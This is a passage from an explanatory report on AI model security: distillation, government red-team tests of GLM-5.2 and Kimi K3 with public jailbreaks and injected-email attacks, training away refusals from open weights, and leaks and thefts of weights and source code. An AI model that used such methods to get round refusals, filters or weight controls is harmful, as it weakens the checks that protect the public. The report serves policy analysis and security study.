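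Safeguards such as account rules and separate filters can't pass to a copy because they run on the provider's servers, outside the model. A student model can at most learn to imitate the refusals they produce.

CAISI's tests found some safeguards in GLM-5.2, so they don't support the broad claim that distilled models lack them. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. None of the public attacks CAISI tried took over the model while it worked with emails and documents. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

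Kimi K3 did worse in a joint test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models managed six or seven. These figures compare skill rather than willingness, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network.

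Neither evaluation isolates the effect of distillation. GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse from Claude's answers or from Z.ai's own safety training, and K3 might have been just as compliant without any answers from Claude. Here too, measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service may add, while the American models had their public filters switched on. This makes the comparison of the companies' services uneven, but it is realistic for anyone who downloads GLM-5.2's weights.

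Publishing the weights matters more here than distillation, because anyone can then train away the model's refusals, whether or not it was distilled from Claude. Such a model can still do harm despite the months of lag. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

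## Leaked keys, source code and model weights

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on purpose. A closed model's weights can also become public if somebody steals them or releases them by mistake, however hard the model is to analyse or imitate. Software companies have lost secrets this way for decades, including source code, unprotected copies of games, and keys such as those for CSS, AACS and HDCP.

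### A stolen game and a forgotten file

In early October 2003 the game developer Valve confirmed that somebody had stolen source code for *Half-Life 2* and put it online, more than a year before the game went on sale. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes Valve's co-founder, Gabe Newell, telling fans that someone else had been reading his email since about 11 September. Obfuscation couldn't have helped, because programmers need a readable copy of the code to work on, and vendors obfuscate only the copy they ship.

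Bethesda, the publisher of *Doom Eternal*, accidentally released an unprotected copy of the game in March 2020. HotHardware's *Bethesda Mistakenly Shipped DOOM Eternal With A DRM-Free Executable On Board* reports that one version of the download contained the game's main program twice, once with Denuvo's anti-piracy protection and once without it. Bethesda soon removed the unprotected file with a patch, but the patch couldn't delete copies people had already saved. TechRadar's *Doom Eternal seemingly sabotaged its own Denuvo anti-piracy tech* lists two earlier games with the same problem, *Rage 2* and *Devil May Cry 5*.

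Accidents like these make it harder to measure how long protection lasts. Suppose a publisher releases ten games. Two leak through unprotected files on release day, and crackers break the others after 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 days. The median is 45 days for all ten games and 55 for the eight that crackers had to break. The 45-day figure is more useful to a publisher estimating how long its next game will stay protected, since the publisher could make the same mistake again. The 55-day figure is a better measure of how well the protection resists attack.

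### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, seven days later. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users quickly put the model on other sites and that Meta sent takedown requests.

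By then people were running LLaMA on ordinary equipment. One programmer got the version with 13 billion weights, which takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, to work on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Another built a chatbot that users prompted to write hate speech, but the leak may not have been the cause, because he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

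In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it came from his company. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reports. Mistral had finished the model's main training in late September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B, so the leak came about four months later.

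Miqu competed with Mistral's current models, though Mensch called it an old one. The Decoder reports that in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, the company's best open model, and in some it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold as a service. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer identify whose copy leaked but doesn't undo the leak.

Neither model was strictly closed, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of holders. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten holders and 87% with 200. OpenAI avoids this risk by giving outsiders access to its most capable models through an API, so that the weights "remain controlled", as it told VentureBeat.

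### What Anthropic exposed in 2026

Anthropic had two accidents within a week in March 2026. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a data leak had revealed an unreleased model, Mythos. The leak did not include the model's weights.

Five days later a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a public software library. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to the model on Anthropic's servers. *Inside Claude Code*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that companies usually scramble such code before publishing it. But this release included a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original, so anyone could read more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files.

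*Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March and other reports to 31 March, so the code was public for about a day at most before Shou found it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that within hours people had saved the whole codebase on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic withdrew the release, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies. The company confirmed the exposure to reporters and blamed human error, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* describes it as the second such leak in a year.

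Rivals could now study how Anthropic had built a successful agent. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) says the files also contained signs of unreleased features and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The prompts were probably the smallest loss, because Anthropic already publishes system prompts voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, praises it for doing so in its assessment of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The model itself stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a copy of Claude Code still needed access to Claude or another model to work.

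In April an unauthorised group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched it for selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, says the group got in through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Limited release may have kept distillers away from this model, but it didn't keep everyone out. The group had only access to the model, which Anthropic could withdraw, unlike a copy of the weights.

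### What a thief gains that a distiller doesn't

Someone who steals a model's weights has the exact model, including abilities that a copier would never have thought to ask about. Distillation requires collecting the model's answers and training a student model on them, and it usually loses some of the original's ability, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. A thief would need only enough hardware to run the stolen model.

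The thief also avoids safeguards that can limit a distiller, such as those that spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Claude Fable's computer security skills. The weights contain those skills, and filters on Anthropic's servers can't block requests to a copy running elsewhere. Anyone with the file can also train away the model's refusals.

The developer can't cut off a stolen copy of a model or see what the thief does with it. The thief can query it without limit and read its complete reasoning traces, which developers now hide from customers, so theft also makes distillation easier.

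At the recent pace of progress on Epoch's index, a stolen copy of the leading model would be about seven points behind the new leader after six months. Its holder could train it further, but would need researchers and computing power to keep up. The developer can regain its lead by releasing better models, but the stolen copy stays outside its control and remains as dangerous as it was on the day of the theft unless defences improve.

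### How well developers guard their weights

The usual yardstick is the set of five security levels in the 2024 report by RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
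| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND identified 38 kinds of attack on AI model weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The recommended defences include keeping the weights in few places, giving few people access to them and protecting them even while the model is running. But a model has to be connected to the outside world to serve customers, and RAND warned that current methods probably can't secure complex future models that have to interact with the internet, according to SecurityWeek.

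*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which means they could stop criminals but not a determined state. This is an outsider's estimate, and a company that published enough detail to confirm or refute it would also help attackers.

Weight security is one of the elements that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds across the safety policies of a dozen companies, but the promises vary:

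- *Anthropic* went furthest. Its policy said that a future standard, ASL-4, would protect weights against theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found this hard to believe without a fuller plan and judged that Anthropic wasn't on track. Anthropic has since weakened another part of the policy, its commitments to pause development, and the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse that change.
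- *Google DeepMind* recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that it doesn't specify the measures, which it expects to change substantially. The AI Lab Watch post adds that its plans stop at SL4, so they don't cover a state's top-priority operation.

We can't easily check whether companies keep such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' policies, which cover much more than security, and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had met them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%. Another RAND report identifies competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary security. A developer that spends months tightening access to its weights bears the whole cost and may fall behind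 rivals that skip this work.

Training methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND explains in a follow-up study that knowledge of these methods is more widely distributed, whereas a developer can keep weights on a few well-defended systems. An employee who understands a new training method can also explain it in a conversation, which is impossible with a trillion weights. The study describes 44 kinds of attack on such knowledge and concludes that companies can still reduce the risk substantially with practical measures.

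### Two incidents in October 2026

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, a week after the company found a recording device hidden in a conference room. Officials say he wanted to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company fired him, and the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

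Later that month a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were never exposed.

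Cathedral sells cybersecurity and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic was about to file to sell shares to the public, so both have reasons to slant their accounts. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic said Cathedral had tried and failed for days to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, the defences closest to the model worked better than those around the office. But meeting transcripts and private conversations might show a spy how a company trains its models, so a developer can keep its weights safe and still lose valuable secrets.

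### No confirmed theft of a leading closed model

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is good evidence that nobody has posted such weights publicly, because people noticed the LLaMA and Miqu leaks within days. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen any, because copying leaves the original in place, and a government or rival company would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

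How much the lack of reported thefts should reassure us depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a theft has happened. Hearing of none lowers that chance only to about 16% if 25% of thefts would become public, but to about 1% if 95% would.

Companies don't always announce break-ins they know about. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about the company's technology, but the public learned of the break-in only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

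The behaviour of Chinese labs is some indirect evidence that they don't hold the newest American models. A lab that openly offered a stolen copy of the best American model would match its scores exactly, yet the leading Chinese models were still months behind in the summer of 2026. Alibaba would also have had little reason to collect 151 million exchanges with Claude through false accounts if it already had the current weights. Neither fact is evidence about whether an intelligence agency has stolen a model and used it in secret.
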